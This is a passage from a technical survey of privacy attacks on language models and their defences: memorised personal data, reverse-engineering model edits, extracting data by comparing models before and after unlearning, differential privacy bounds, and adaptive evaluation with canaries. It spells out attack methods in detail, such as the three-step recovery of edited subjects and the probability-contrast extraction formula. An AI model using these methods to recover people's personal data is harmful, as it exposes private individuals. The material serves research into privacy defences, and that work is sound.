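Removing data may still reduce leakage overall, even though it can expose particular people. In another experiment, the researchers trained ten models on 10%, 20%, and up to 100% of the addresses, and sampled text from each. They then compared every pair of models on the addresses in both training sets. In 41 of the 45 pairs, the model trained on more addresses leaked more of the shared ones, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

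Further training can also expose an address that seemed safe. The researchers found 177 cases in which a model could not reproduce an address soon after training on it, but could after training on later text. When they removed later text containing similar names, the model reproduced only ten of these addresses. A company that keeps fine-tuning its model therefore can't rely on an earlier test for leaks, even for data it hasn't used since. The researchers did not test approximate unlearning, which often includes further training on the data to be kept.

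All of these leaks are open to an attacker who has only queries.

### What an edit reveals about its target

An attacker who has a model's weights from before and after an edit can use the difference to find out whom the edit was about. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed this for ROME, MEMIT and a related method, AlphaEdit.

These methods calculate the change in the weights from a *key*, the activations that the subject's name produces at the edited layer. For a single fact edited with ROME,

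(change in weights) × C = r·kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the key, r is the difference between the layer's new and old outputs for that key, and C is a matrix describing which activations are common in ordinary text. An attacker can estimate C from public text, and about 100 samples were enough in the tests. The expression in brackets is a single number, so every row of the result is a multiple of k. If k is (3, 1), the rows might be (6, 2) and (−3, −1).

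The attack then has three steps:

1. Run each name from a list of candidates through the old model and pick the one whose activations lie closest to that line. When the edit covers many facts, the rows are mixtures of all the keys, and the attacker picks the names that fit the mixtures best.
2. Try a list of phrasings, such as "lives in", with each name. Editing makes a model very sure of its new answer, so the phrasing with the largest relative drop in uncertainty is probably the edited one.
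3. Ask the old model the same question, since it still gives the original answer.

The first step works because the activations at the end of a name depend little on the words around it.

Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 public facts at a time in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, the attack identified 94% to 99% of the subjects. It ranked the right phrasing first about half the time and recovered the original answer on the first try for 32% to 35% of the facts. With 20 tries per fact, it recovered 74% to 81%. On a second dataset, it recovered only 7% to 28% on the first try.

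An attacker who lacked the weights but could see both versions' token probabilities did worse as the number of edits grew. With Llama 3 and the first dataset, this attacker identified 96% of the subjects after ten edits and 68% after 100.

The attacker's lists always contained the right name and phrasing, which made the task easier. Someone with the old model could also have asked it about every person on the list without knowing about the edit. The edit gives them a short list of people whose data the developer thought worth removing, but they would still have to extract a phone number from the old model.

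PME, which replaces email addresses with a dummy, calculates its changes with almost the same formula as MEMIT, so its edits may leave a similar trace. However, PME's keys come from the end of a long prompt, and Sun and colleagues did not test the method.

One proposed defence, *subspace camouflage*, mixes the keys of unrelated real subjects into the calculation of the edit. The edit keeps its effect on the true subjects, but the rows point towards a mixture of true and false ones. With MEMIT on Llama 3, this moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51, about the best possible for 100 subjects, to 394, and the edits still worked 96% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the strongest camouflage cut the success rate of the edits from 94% to 46%.

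An average rank of 394 would still narrow down a list of many thousands of names. The camouflage also preserves the change in the model's answers, so an attacker with both versions of the model may still be able to find the subjects by comparing answers.

### Comparing models before and after exact unlearning

Retraining from scratch leaves no edit to analyse, but the old and new models still differ in what they learned from the removed data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used this difference to extract more of the data than the old model gives up by itself. Their attack scores each possible next token by

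score = log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new))

where p is the probability that each model gives to the token. A w above 1 exaggerates the difference between the models.

Suppose a patient's record continues with "asthma". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.2 and "pain" 0.4, while the new model gives them 0.05 and 0.4. Greedy decoding from the old model picks "pain". With w = 2, the score is log(0.2² / 0.05) = log 0.8 for "asthma" and log(0.4² / 0.4) = log 0.4 for "pain", so the attack picks "asthma". The attack excludes tokens that have a very low probability under the old model, because a small accidental difference between the models could give them a high score.

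The researchers fine-tuned models on several datasets and then retrained them without part of the data, normally 10%. The attacker knew the beginning of each removed text, or the question in the case of TOFU. The table shows how often one greedy output contained the whole of the rest:

| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
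| News articles, Llama2-7b | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7b | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Exact unlearning worked well against attackers who had only the model released after unlearning. Attackers who had kept the model from before unlearning could already extract some of the data, and the release of the new model helped them extract more.

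The size of that gain is uncertain. The attacker took one output per text, so the results don't show how much the new model would add for someone who samples the old one thousands of times. The researchers also tuned w on the same news data they used for testing. Assuming they removed the usual 10% of the 1,000 medical records, the attack recovered 21 records instead of 14. The gain was also smaller when the old model had memorised more of its training data.

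The attack needs token probabilities from both versions of the model. An attacker can get them by downloading both sets of weights, or by saving the probabilities from an earlier attack on an online service and querying it again after the update. A service that returns only text would block the attack in this form.

Wu, Pang and colleagues tried two defences. Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times the amount removed, lowered extraction only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training updates brought extraction down to about the level of the old model alone, but the resulting model was hardly better on the retained data than before fine-tuning.

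### Answers that mark a record as removed

Even without an older version of the model to compare against, an attacker may notice that a model behaves oddly when asked about a certain person. This could reveal that the person's data was in the training set and that someone had it removed.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured this risk for eleven unlearning methods with an attacker who sees only text. The attacker asks about TOFU authors that the model has unlearned, and asks similar questions about invented authors that it never saw. Each answer gets up to four scores:

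- its similarity to 100 standard ways of saying "I don't know"
- whether another language model finds it consistent with the speaker not knowing
- whether it opens in the first person or contains words such as "not" and "can't", a score used only for a method that trains the model to refuse
- how much it repeats itself

The attacker converts each score into a percentile and keeps the highest, so an answer stands out even if only one of its scores is unusual.

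The result is the chance that an attacker, given one removed author and one the model never saw, can tell which is which. Guessing gives 50%, and the result for a model retrained without the removed authors was close to that. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the chance was 87% for GradDiff, 73% for RMU and about 60% for the methods that were hardest to detect. GradDiff often made the model repeat phrases, which revealed the removal. Some methods instead made answers about removed authors look less odd than answers about invented ones, but an attacker who knows this can pick the less odd answer instead.

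Model size made a large difference. With 8 billion parameters, the attacker's chance of picking the removed person was only about 55% for GradDiff, but still about 76% for RMU. These figures are for a choice between two people when the attacker knows that exactly one was removed. At the same level of accuracy, an attacker with a long list of names, only a few of which had been removed, would wrongly identify many people as removed.

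Editing could leave an even clearer sign that a developer intervened. If a model gives "mail@domain.com" for one person but generates plausible addresses for everyone else, a single query may be enough to reveal the edit. The paper did not test this kind of edit.

Tiwary and colleagues also want providers to be able to prove that they have carried out a deletion. If the old and new models differ too little on the removed data, further training widens the gap, but this also makes the removal easier for outsiders to detect. To hide the removal, the service drafts its answers with the *old* model, checks each draft against the new one, and redrafts up to three times if the answer looks like removed data. This brought the chance of detection to between 61% and 65% for all eleven methods, a large improvement for GradDiff but none for the methods that were already hard to detect.

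The old model, with all the private data, therefore stays in use behind a filter. Tiwary and colleagues warn that an attacker with the weights could use the widened gap to extract the data people had asked to delete, and that the method would carry severe privacy risks for models with public weights.

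## Limits on leakage that hold for any number of queries

Editing, unlearning and even retraining can expose people unexpectedly because nothing limits how much one person's data affects the weights. Differential privacy sets such a limit during training. Suppose a developer trains a model twice on the same data, except that one record is missing the second time. Training involves random choices, so each run could end in many different sets of weights. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any record and any event,

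P(event, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(event, without the record) + δ

and the same is true with the two runs swapped. The event can be anything about the finished weights, such as the model ranking a certain phone number first. With ε (epsilon) at 1, and leaving δ aside, the record can make an event at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε at 8, it can make it 2,981 times as likely.

The second parameter, δ (delta), is an extra probability allowed beyond the limit. It has to be tiny, because a program that picked one of 100,000 records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000.

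The inequality has to hold whatever other records are in the data. Removing some people's records can still make someone else easier to attack, as in the onion effect, but it can't raise the leakage about anyone above the limit.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates a gradient for each (a vector that gives the direction in which to change the weights) and averages them. DP-SGD adds two steps:

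1. *Clipping.* It shortens every gradient longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. *Noise.* It adds random numbers with a standard deviation of σC to the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the batch size.

After clipping, one example can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Software adds up the privacy loss over the training steps and reports the total as ε and δ, as *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes for a model trained on patient records. The amount of noise does not depend on the batch size, so with a larger batch the noise is smaller relative to the sum.

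### Why more queries can't raise the limit

Let M(D) be the weights after training with the record and M(D′) the weights after training without it. Let f be everything an attacker then does with the weights, which could include drawing a million outputs, revising prompts, fine-tuning the model or reading its activations. For any result S that the attacker might reach, let T be the set of all weights that lead f to S. Then

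P(f(M(D)) = S) = P(M(D) is in T)

≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in T) + δ

= e^ε × P(f(M(D′)) = S) + δ

The middle line is the definition of differential privacy, and the other two restate what T means. If the attack uses random numbers, as sampling does, the argument holds for each possible series of them and therefore for the average over all series. The proof doesn't depend on the number of queries, so more queries may bring an attacker closer to the limit, but neither more queries nor having the model's weights can change the limit.

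None of the evidence for editing, steering or unlearning establishes a limit that holds for any number of queries. PrivacyScalpel's 0.0% covers four prompt templates, and RULE's 4.1% covers 128 outputs per question. Those figures come from attacks that failed, while the proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried, because its only assumption about f is that the attacker doesn't use the private data again.

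An operator could instead train a model normally and add noise to each answer. Each answer then uses the private data again, so k answers with a privacy budget of ε each can add up to a total privacy loss of kε. According to OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition*, an operator can stay within a fixed total of ε by giving each of k answers a budget of ε/k, which makes each answer less accurate. With a total of 8 and 256 answers, each gets about 0.03. Without such a limit, an attacker could ask the same question many times and average away the noise. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out exactly how fast privacy degrades in the worst case. Training a second model on the same records also adds to the privacy loss, because it uses the data again.

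### What the limit means for a phone number

Suppose the event is that an attacker names someone's phone number correctly. If the person's record was not in the data, the attacker can only guess, with some chance c of being right. The definition then gives

chance of success ≤ e^ε × c + δ

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proves this limit with δ = 0 for an attacker who has the weights and knows every other training record. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the probability that the attacker fails gives a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − c − δ), which is lower than the first when c is large. The table shows the lower of the two limits, with δ set to 0.

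| What the attacker starts with | Chance without the record | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess at a random ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 256 guesses at the same number | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 13,000 |
| One guess, with seven of the ten digits known | 0.1% | 0.27% | 99.97% |
| One guess at an email address that follows a common pattern | 5% | 13.6% | 99.97% |

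An ε of 8 gives a useful limit only for secrets that are very hard to guess. Once the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the record reaches about 1 in 3,000, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. An ε of 1 still limits the attacker in all four cases.

The second row also shows that querying the model a million times doesn't change c, but that an attacker who can check 256 candidate numbers elsewhere, for instance by calling them, multiplies c by 256. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) shows that an attacker who will accept any one of n records also effectively gets n tries. With 100,000 people in the data, the limit of 1 in 3.4 million becomes about 3% for an attacker who wants anybody's number. A large δ can matter even more, since a δ of 1 in 100,000 keeps the limit for one person's number above 1 in 100,000 no matter how small ε is.

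In practice, an ε of 8 or 10 may protect people much better than the table suggests. Balle and colleagues found that even large values of ε were enough to stop their best attempts to reconstruct training images. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limits are loose partly because a single pair of ε and δ is a crude description of a training procedure. A fuller description gives tighter limits. For example, the US Census Bureau released state-level data from 2020 with ε = 10.6. Under the standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. Under the paper's calculation, the increase is at most 52 points, and less than 0.001 points for an illness that affects one person in 10,000.

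That last figure depends on a good estimate of c, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer by choosing a c that is too low. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that the usual calculation takes c from the most likely value of the secret, so an attacker could reconstruct a much rarer value without exceeding the limit.

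### One person, many records

The guarantee covers one record, and the developer chooses what counts as a record. If someone's phone number is in k records, ε becomes kε for that number, and δ grows too.

The clearest example is VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained privately from the start and released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a random ten-digit number occurs in only one sequence, one guess at it succeeds with a probability of at most about 1 in 1.2 billion. But if it occurs in four sequences, its ε is 8. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For a number in a document included seven times, ε would be 14, so the guarantee would allow the model to make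 an attacker's success up to 1.2 million times as likely.

The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. In the announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, though it can generally provide one that many sequences contain.

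Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, the rates were 9.8% and 13.6%. VaultGemma's training data are not public, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that it was trained on these passages. But one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long code that a model could hardly guess.

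This result is consistent with the guarantee, which was not meant to cover frequently repeated text. It still matters for PII because an email address can appear in every message its owner sends. A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' emails can address this by treating all of one customer's emails as a single record, though this requires adding more noise. For web text, Kulynych and colleagues consider protecting individuals this way often infeasible, because nobody can find every document that mentions a given person.

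Private fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model memorised an address from the web, the address is still there. The proof also holds only if the software correctly implements the mathematics. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, discusses common pitfalls in putting differential privacy into practice. An audit with planted records can catch some of them.

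### The cost in accuracy

Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Even so, its developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often it gets facts wrong. They had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles and used another language model to check the claims against the originals. The table combines some of their results with the VaultGemma Team's.

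| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma did no better on the science articles than GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and could not have been trained on them because they were all written after 2020. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. Gemma 2 2B had the same training mixture as VaultGemma and scored 49.4% and 50.3% on the two sets of articles, though its larger size probably helped.

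Private fine-tuning did less harm. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 articles, including the ones about AI. The share of correct claims about AI rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 33.8% with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it fell to 31.6%, so the model seems to have learned nothing about these topics. On the science articles the loss was under three points, and private fine-tuning hardly affected facts the model already knew from its original training.

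Differential privacy should in principle suppress rare details and leave common knowledge alone. But in a small test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even those it saw 900 times. The training set had only about 580 examples, too few to average out much of the noise. The result is therefore more relevant to companies with small datasets than to developers who train on the whole web.

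DP-SGD also takes more memory and computation than ordinary training because it requires the length of every example's gradient, which ordinary training doesn't calculate. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate these lengths with a random method instead. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on long texts, this saved a lot of memory and computation, and the model performed as well as with standard DP-SGD. The method doesn't reduce the noise that a given ε requires. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code.

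### Editing a privately trained model

DEPN's tests had already shown the trade-off, since private training lowered exposure much further than the edit and made predictions worse. A developer could hope to get the best of both by training with a fairly large ε and then editing the model. Hughes and colleagues tried this with PATCH. These are their results for private training alone at ε = 8, with the same attack as in their other tests:

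| Model | Recall, ordinary → private training | Perplexity, ordinary → private training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 5.43% → 2.27% | 10.26 → 18.27 |
| GPT2-Medium | 6.97% → 6.12% | 8.72 → 14.91 |
| GPT2-Large | 10.92% → 5.38% | 9.14 → 12.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.26% → 0.57% | 13.48 → 20.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.86% → 0.53% | 8.13 → 15.66 |

GPT2-Medium leaked almost as much as before, although its perplexity rose by 71%. This may be because the same names appear in many of the court records used for training, which makes the guarantee for each name much weaker than ε = 8.

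Adding PATCH reduced recall to about 1% or less on every model. On GPT2-Small, recall fell below 0.5% with little loss of quality, as perplexity was 19.5. On Llama-3.2-1B, recall fell close to zero but perplexity rose to 32. The paper reports two different perplexities for private training alone, 27 in its text and 15.66 in its full results, so the edit either raised perplexity slightly or doubled it. Hughes and colleagues also say that Qwen3-1.7B did not stay useful.

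The side effect described earlier, in which GPT2-Large's precision reached about 80%, appeared only after the edit. With private training alone, precision was 42%, close to the undefended model's 40%.

The ε = 8 guarantee also no longer holds for the combined model. PATCH uses passages from the private data to choose which connections to cut, and the ε from training doesn't account for this second use. The edit is not a valid f in the proof, because f may use only the weights.

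To fix this, Hughes and colleagues propose searching for the circuits on a separate dataset. The edit would then just process the trained weights further, so the guarantee from training would still hold. Steering with a vector computed from public emails also keeps the guarantee, but unlearning on a private forget set uses the private data again. Hughes and colleagues' results come from circuits they found on the private data, so it is still unknown how well PATCH works with circuits found on a separate dataset.

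## How to assess a privacy defence against a strong adversary

No proof shows that editing, steering or unlearning protects private data, so the evidence for them is only as strong as the attacks researchers have tried on them.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five defences for image classifiers and found that the usual tests had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. They attribute this to three faults in the tests: averaging over all the training data, using attacks that ignore how the defence works, and comparing the defence with poorly tuned differential privacy. Most tests of privacy defences for language models have at least one of these faults.

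### State the attacker and the claim

An evaluator should first write down what the attacker knows, what they can see and check, how many outputs they can draw, and whether they know about the defence. The evaluator should then state a claim that a test could disprove, such as "Nobody who sees only text and draws up to 256 outputs about a person can get that person's phone number." One leaked number would refute that claim, whereas "Steering reduces leakage" is too vague. Stating the claim before testing also stops the evaluator from narrowing the definition of the attacker after an attack succeeds.

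The claim must also specify whose privacy counts. Aerni and colleagues point out that a test can measure either the share of records an attacker can identify or whether the attacker can identify any record, and that researchers rarely say which they mean. A company may accept a defence that leaves only 0.1% of its customers exposed, but those customers still lose their privacy.

### Attack the defence with knowledge of it

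One of the five defences, HAMP, scrambles a classifier's reported confidence but keeps its ranking of the possible labels. The standard membership inference attack, which relies on confidence, identified only 2.1% of the training photographs at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. Aerni and colleagues then ignored the confidence and checked whether the classifier gave the right label to 18 slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph. This identified almost three times as many, which shows that HAMP had hidden the information from the standard attack without removing it.

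The same thing happens outside privacy. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions by adapting their attacks to each one.

For a language model, adapting means searching for attacks on the defended model instead of reusing those that worked before. To test an edit, the tester should try wordings that the developer did not use. To test steering, they should optimise prompts while the steering is on. If outsiders can get the weights of an unlearned model, the tester should also fine-tune it briefly and round its weights. The search and the final test should use data about different people, because an optimised prompt could otherwise contain the answers.

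When an adaptive attack fails, the tester needs to show that it would have recovered the information if the model still held it. Deeb and Roger did this by hiding birth years in layers that unlearning could not change and then recovering most of them.

### Plot leakage against the query budget

A test with one query budget measures the leak rate only at that budget. For any fixed prompt, a tester who can read the token probabilities can calculate the rate at other budgets by working out each person's chance of at least one leak and averaging over everyone.

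Suppose one defence leaves each person with a 0.1% chance of a leak per output. Another protects 98% of people completely but leaves the other 2% with a 50% chance per output. With one output per person, the first defence exposes 0.1% of people and the second 1%. With 1,000, the first exposes about 63% and the second 2%. Someone who tested only one output per person would therefore choose the first defence, which is much worse against an attacker who can draw 1,000.

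The plot should therefore extend at least to the attacker's stated budget. If the curve is still rising there, a somewhat larger budget would expose more people.

### What zero leaks can show

When none of n independent trials leaks, Scholten and colleagues use 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the 95% upper limit on the probability of a leak. For large n, this is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is roughly −3.

PrivacyScalpel's 13,200 prompts without a leak would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 3/13,200, or 0.023%, which is one leak in 4,400 outputs. If each person's address had that probability of appearing in a sampled output, an attacker who drew 256 outputs per person would still expose nearly 190 of the 3,300 people.

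But the 13,200 trials are not independent. Four prompts ask about each person, and if the model never memorised someone's address, all four will probably fail. In the extreme case, the four prompts count as one trial, so n is 3,300 and the limit is 0.09%. Results for different people may not be independent either. Nakka and colleagues found 404 email domains among 3,333 people in a similar list. If the defence works or fails for a whole domain at a time, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

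Most of the prompts also failed to produce the right address before steering, so they are hardly evidence that the defence works. Only about 680 did produce it. Zero leaks among those 680 puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.44%, but they may concern as few as 170 people, and counting people instead of prompts would raise the limit to 1.8%.

The test shows very little about any one person. Even if Frikha and colleagues sampled the outputs, four outputs without a leak rule out only leak probabilities above about 53%.

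None of these limits applies to other prompts. The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases that matter, but the researchers' four templates are not a random sample of what an attacker might type. Testing another 10,000 names with the same templates would lower the limit for those templates but would provide no evidence about a fifth.

### Test the most exposed people

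Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with averages using a hypothetical "defence" that reveals whether one particular record was in the training data and nothing about any other record. In a test on 50,000 records, this raises an attack's overall success rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass. Adding more safe records to the test would make the defence look even better without protecting the person it exposes.

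Real models also expose some records far more than others. The researchers used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to measure how often an attack could identify each photograph as training data. The attacker trains similar classifiers with and without a photograph, records both groups' confidence scores for that photograph, and checks which group's scores are closer to the target classifier's.

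They set the attack to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the photographs that were not in the training data. This *false-positive rate* has to be low because an attacker who is nearly certain about even a few people has invaded their privacy. Being right 55% of the time about everybody reveals little about anyone. At this setting, the attack identified 4% of the training photographs overall, and it identified the most vulnerable one 99.9% of the time.

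Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models to test a defence. Aerni and colleagues therefore use *canaries*, records planted in the training data to imitate the most vulnerable real ones. They train 64 models and plant each of 500 canaries in a random half of them. The attack guesses whether each canary was in each model's training data, which gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about canaries that were left out. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 16 of those 16,000 guesses are wrong, which is enough to measure the rate.

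The result depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 random photographs, it would be close to the 4% average. The most vulnerable photograph reached 99.9%, but the 500 most vulnerable real photographs gave 63%, because vulnerability falls steeply after the first few. Photographs with random wrong labels came close to 99.9%.

The table shows how the five defences performed when the researchers used canaries and adapted the attack where the standard one seemed unsuitable. All figures are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The undefended classifier's 13.4% is higher than the 4% above because the set-up differed.

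| Defence | Identified, random photographs and standard attack | Identified, canaries and adapted attack | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP (scrambles confidence) | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| SimCLR (learns mostly without labels) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not see the photograph) | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
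| RelaxLoss (stops the model from fitting its data too closely) | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |

DFKD looked like the best defence in the usual test but was the second worst when tested with canaries. Its final model is trained only on synthetic images, but these evidently carry over what an earlier model memorised from real photographs.

SELENA shows why the canaries have to suit the defence. Photographs with wrong labels had a vulnerability rate of only 13.8% by themselves, but the rate rose to 52.7% when the training data also contained a near-duplicate of the photograph. SELENA's developers had proved that part of their method reveals nothing about a photograph to someone who asks only about that photograph, but the proof did not cover what the model learns from similar photographs.

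For PII, the natural canary is an invented person with a random phone number, much like the random number that Carlini and colleagues planted in financial news. Nobody can guess the number, so a correct answer has to come from the training data. The canaries should also differ from one another, because Aerni and colleagues warn that a model can learn a pattern from many similar canaries, which makes each one less exposed than an unusual record. They should appear about as often as real details do, since testing a number repeated in 500 emails reveals little about the risk to someone whose number appears in only one.

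A developer has to plant canaries before training. If the model has already been trained, the best substitute is to calculate the probability that a single output leaks a person's data, do this for as many real people as possible, and report the highest values as well as the average.

### Include people outside the protected set

DEPN's privacy seesaw and the onion effect both harmed people whose data the developer was not trying to protect at the time. An evaluator should therefore measure each person's exposure before and after the defence, and report how many people's exposure rose and by how much. Some increases will happen by chance, so the evaluator should repeat this with a random edit of equal size.

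Averages can also hide damage to data the model was supposed to keep. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan et al., 2025) measured how four unlearning methods affected accuracy on unusual photographs in the retained data. Accuracy on all the retained photographs stayed between 94% and 98%, but on the unusual ones it was only 45% to 81%. A model retrained without the forget set scored 96% on those same unusual photographs. Similar damage could make a language model worse at handling rare names that nobody asked it to forget.

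### Compare with a retrained model

Membership inference can test unlearning if the attacker tries to tell whether the developer trained on a record and then removed it or never used it, instead of just whether the record was in the training data.

Naderloui and colleagues answer the question by training many models for comparison. Some learn the record and then unlearn it. Others never learn it, but unlearn different records. The attacker queries the target model about the record and calculates

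p(output, if the model learned and unlearned the record) / p(output, if it never learned the record)

A high ratio suggests that the developer removed the record. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, first unlearning random photographs and then unlearning highly memorised ones together with safe ones. The table shows the share of removed photographs that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

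| Unlearning method | Random photographs | Highly memorised photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GA+ (gradient ascent, then fine-tuning) | 7% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with ordinary training) | 4% | 18.48% |
| Scrub (moves away from the old model's answers) | 3% | 8.53% |
| ℓ1-sparse (deletes small weights, then fine-tunes) | 1% | 1.9% |

These figures come from single runs with a few hundred photographs each, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only a few false positives. Small differences are therefore unreliable, but the threefold rise for GA+ is probably real. In small language models, the attack identified up to 54% of the unlearned 7-grams (runs of seven tokens) at the same false-positive rate. This is strong evidence that unlearning can leave a trace, but it does not show that an attacker could extract the text.

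A removed record can look like an unseen one even when the whole model differs from a retrained one. Over ten runs, the privacy attack identified only 1.4% of the highly memorised photographs after unlearning with ℓ1-sparse. When the task was to tell the unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's, the rate was 23.3%. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of an algorithm that turns the model into a random guesser. It would pass a test that compares only removed and unseen records, because the model would perform equally badly on both. They instead compare the outputs for each record with those of retrained models, and report the 95th percentile as well as the average.

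The first NeurIPS competition on unlearning, held in 2023, also used retrained models as the standard. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report that 1,121 teams took part. The task was to make a model that estimates age from photographs of faces forget some of the people it had learned from. For each removed photograph, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained ones and looked for the rule that best told them apart. Suppose the rule mistakes a share a of the retrained models for unlearned ones, and a share b of the unlearned models for retrained ones. Then

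ε = the larger of log((1 − δ − a) / b) and log((1 − δ − b) / a)

If a is 5%, b is 60% and δ is tiny, ε is about 2.1. This ε is on the same scale as the ε in differential privacy, but it is estimated from simple attacks, so it does not guarantee protection against better ones.

Several leading entries beat the existing methods on this measure, although the teams had developed them to do well on it. The most common quick check, which compares average accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's, was a poor guide, since methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different scores. However, the competition's score averaged points over all the removed photographs, so a method could expose a few people completely and lose very few points.

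When retraining would be too expensive, canaries (records of invented people) can partly replace it. Evaluators toss a coin to decide whether each invented person goes into the training data. Testing the model on those left out then shows what it produces about people it was not trained on.

### Compare with differential privacy at equal utility

A defence without a formal privacy guarantee needs some practical advantage over differential privacy, usually a more useful model. Researchers often support this claim by comparing their defence with a privately trained model that has a low ε and poor accuracy. Aerni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the researchers' defence has no guarantee. They instead reduce the noise in DP-SGD until the model is about as accurate as the defended one, even if ε becomes too large to give a meaningful guarantee, and then compare how much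 the two models leak.

At 88% accuracy, the attack identified 2.7% of the canaries under DP-SGD, compared with 28.5% at about the same accuracy under HAMP, the best of the five defences. At 91% accuracy, the attack identified 9.5% under DP-SGD, with an ε above 100 million. An ε that large gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, but DP-SGD's clipping and noise still protected the canaries better than any of the five defences.

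DP-SGD lost this advantage when the researchers raised its accuracy further. At 91.8% accuracy, it exposed 63.2% of the canaries, and SELENA was more accurate and more private. All these results come from one dataset of small photographs, so they may not apply to language models.

Few comparisons of defences for language models are at equal utility. In DEPN's main test, for example, the privately trained model had lower exposure but higher perplexity than the edited one. To find out which defence is better, Wu and colleagues would have had to train the private model with less noise until its perplexity matched the edited model's, and then measure its exposure again.

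### A stronger test of a steering defence

Suppose a company fine-tunes Gemma2-2b on its emails and steers it away from addresses and phone numbers, and a PrivacyScalpel-style test finds no leaks. The company offers the model through a service that returns only text and claims that no user can get anyone's contact details from up to 256 outputs about that person.

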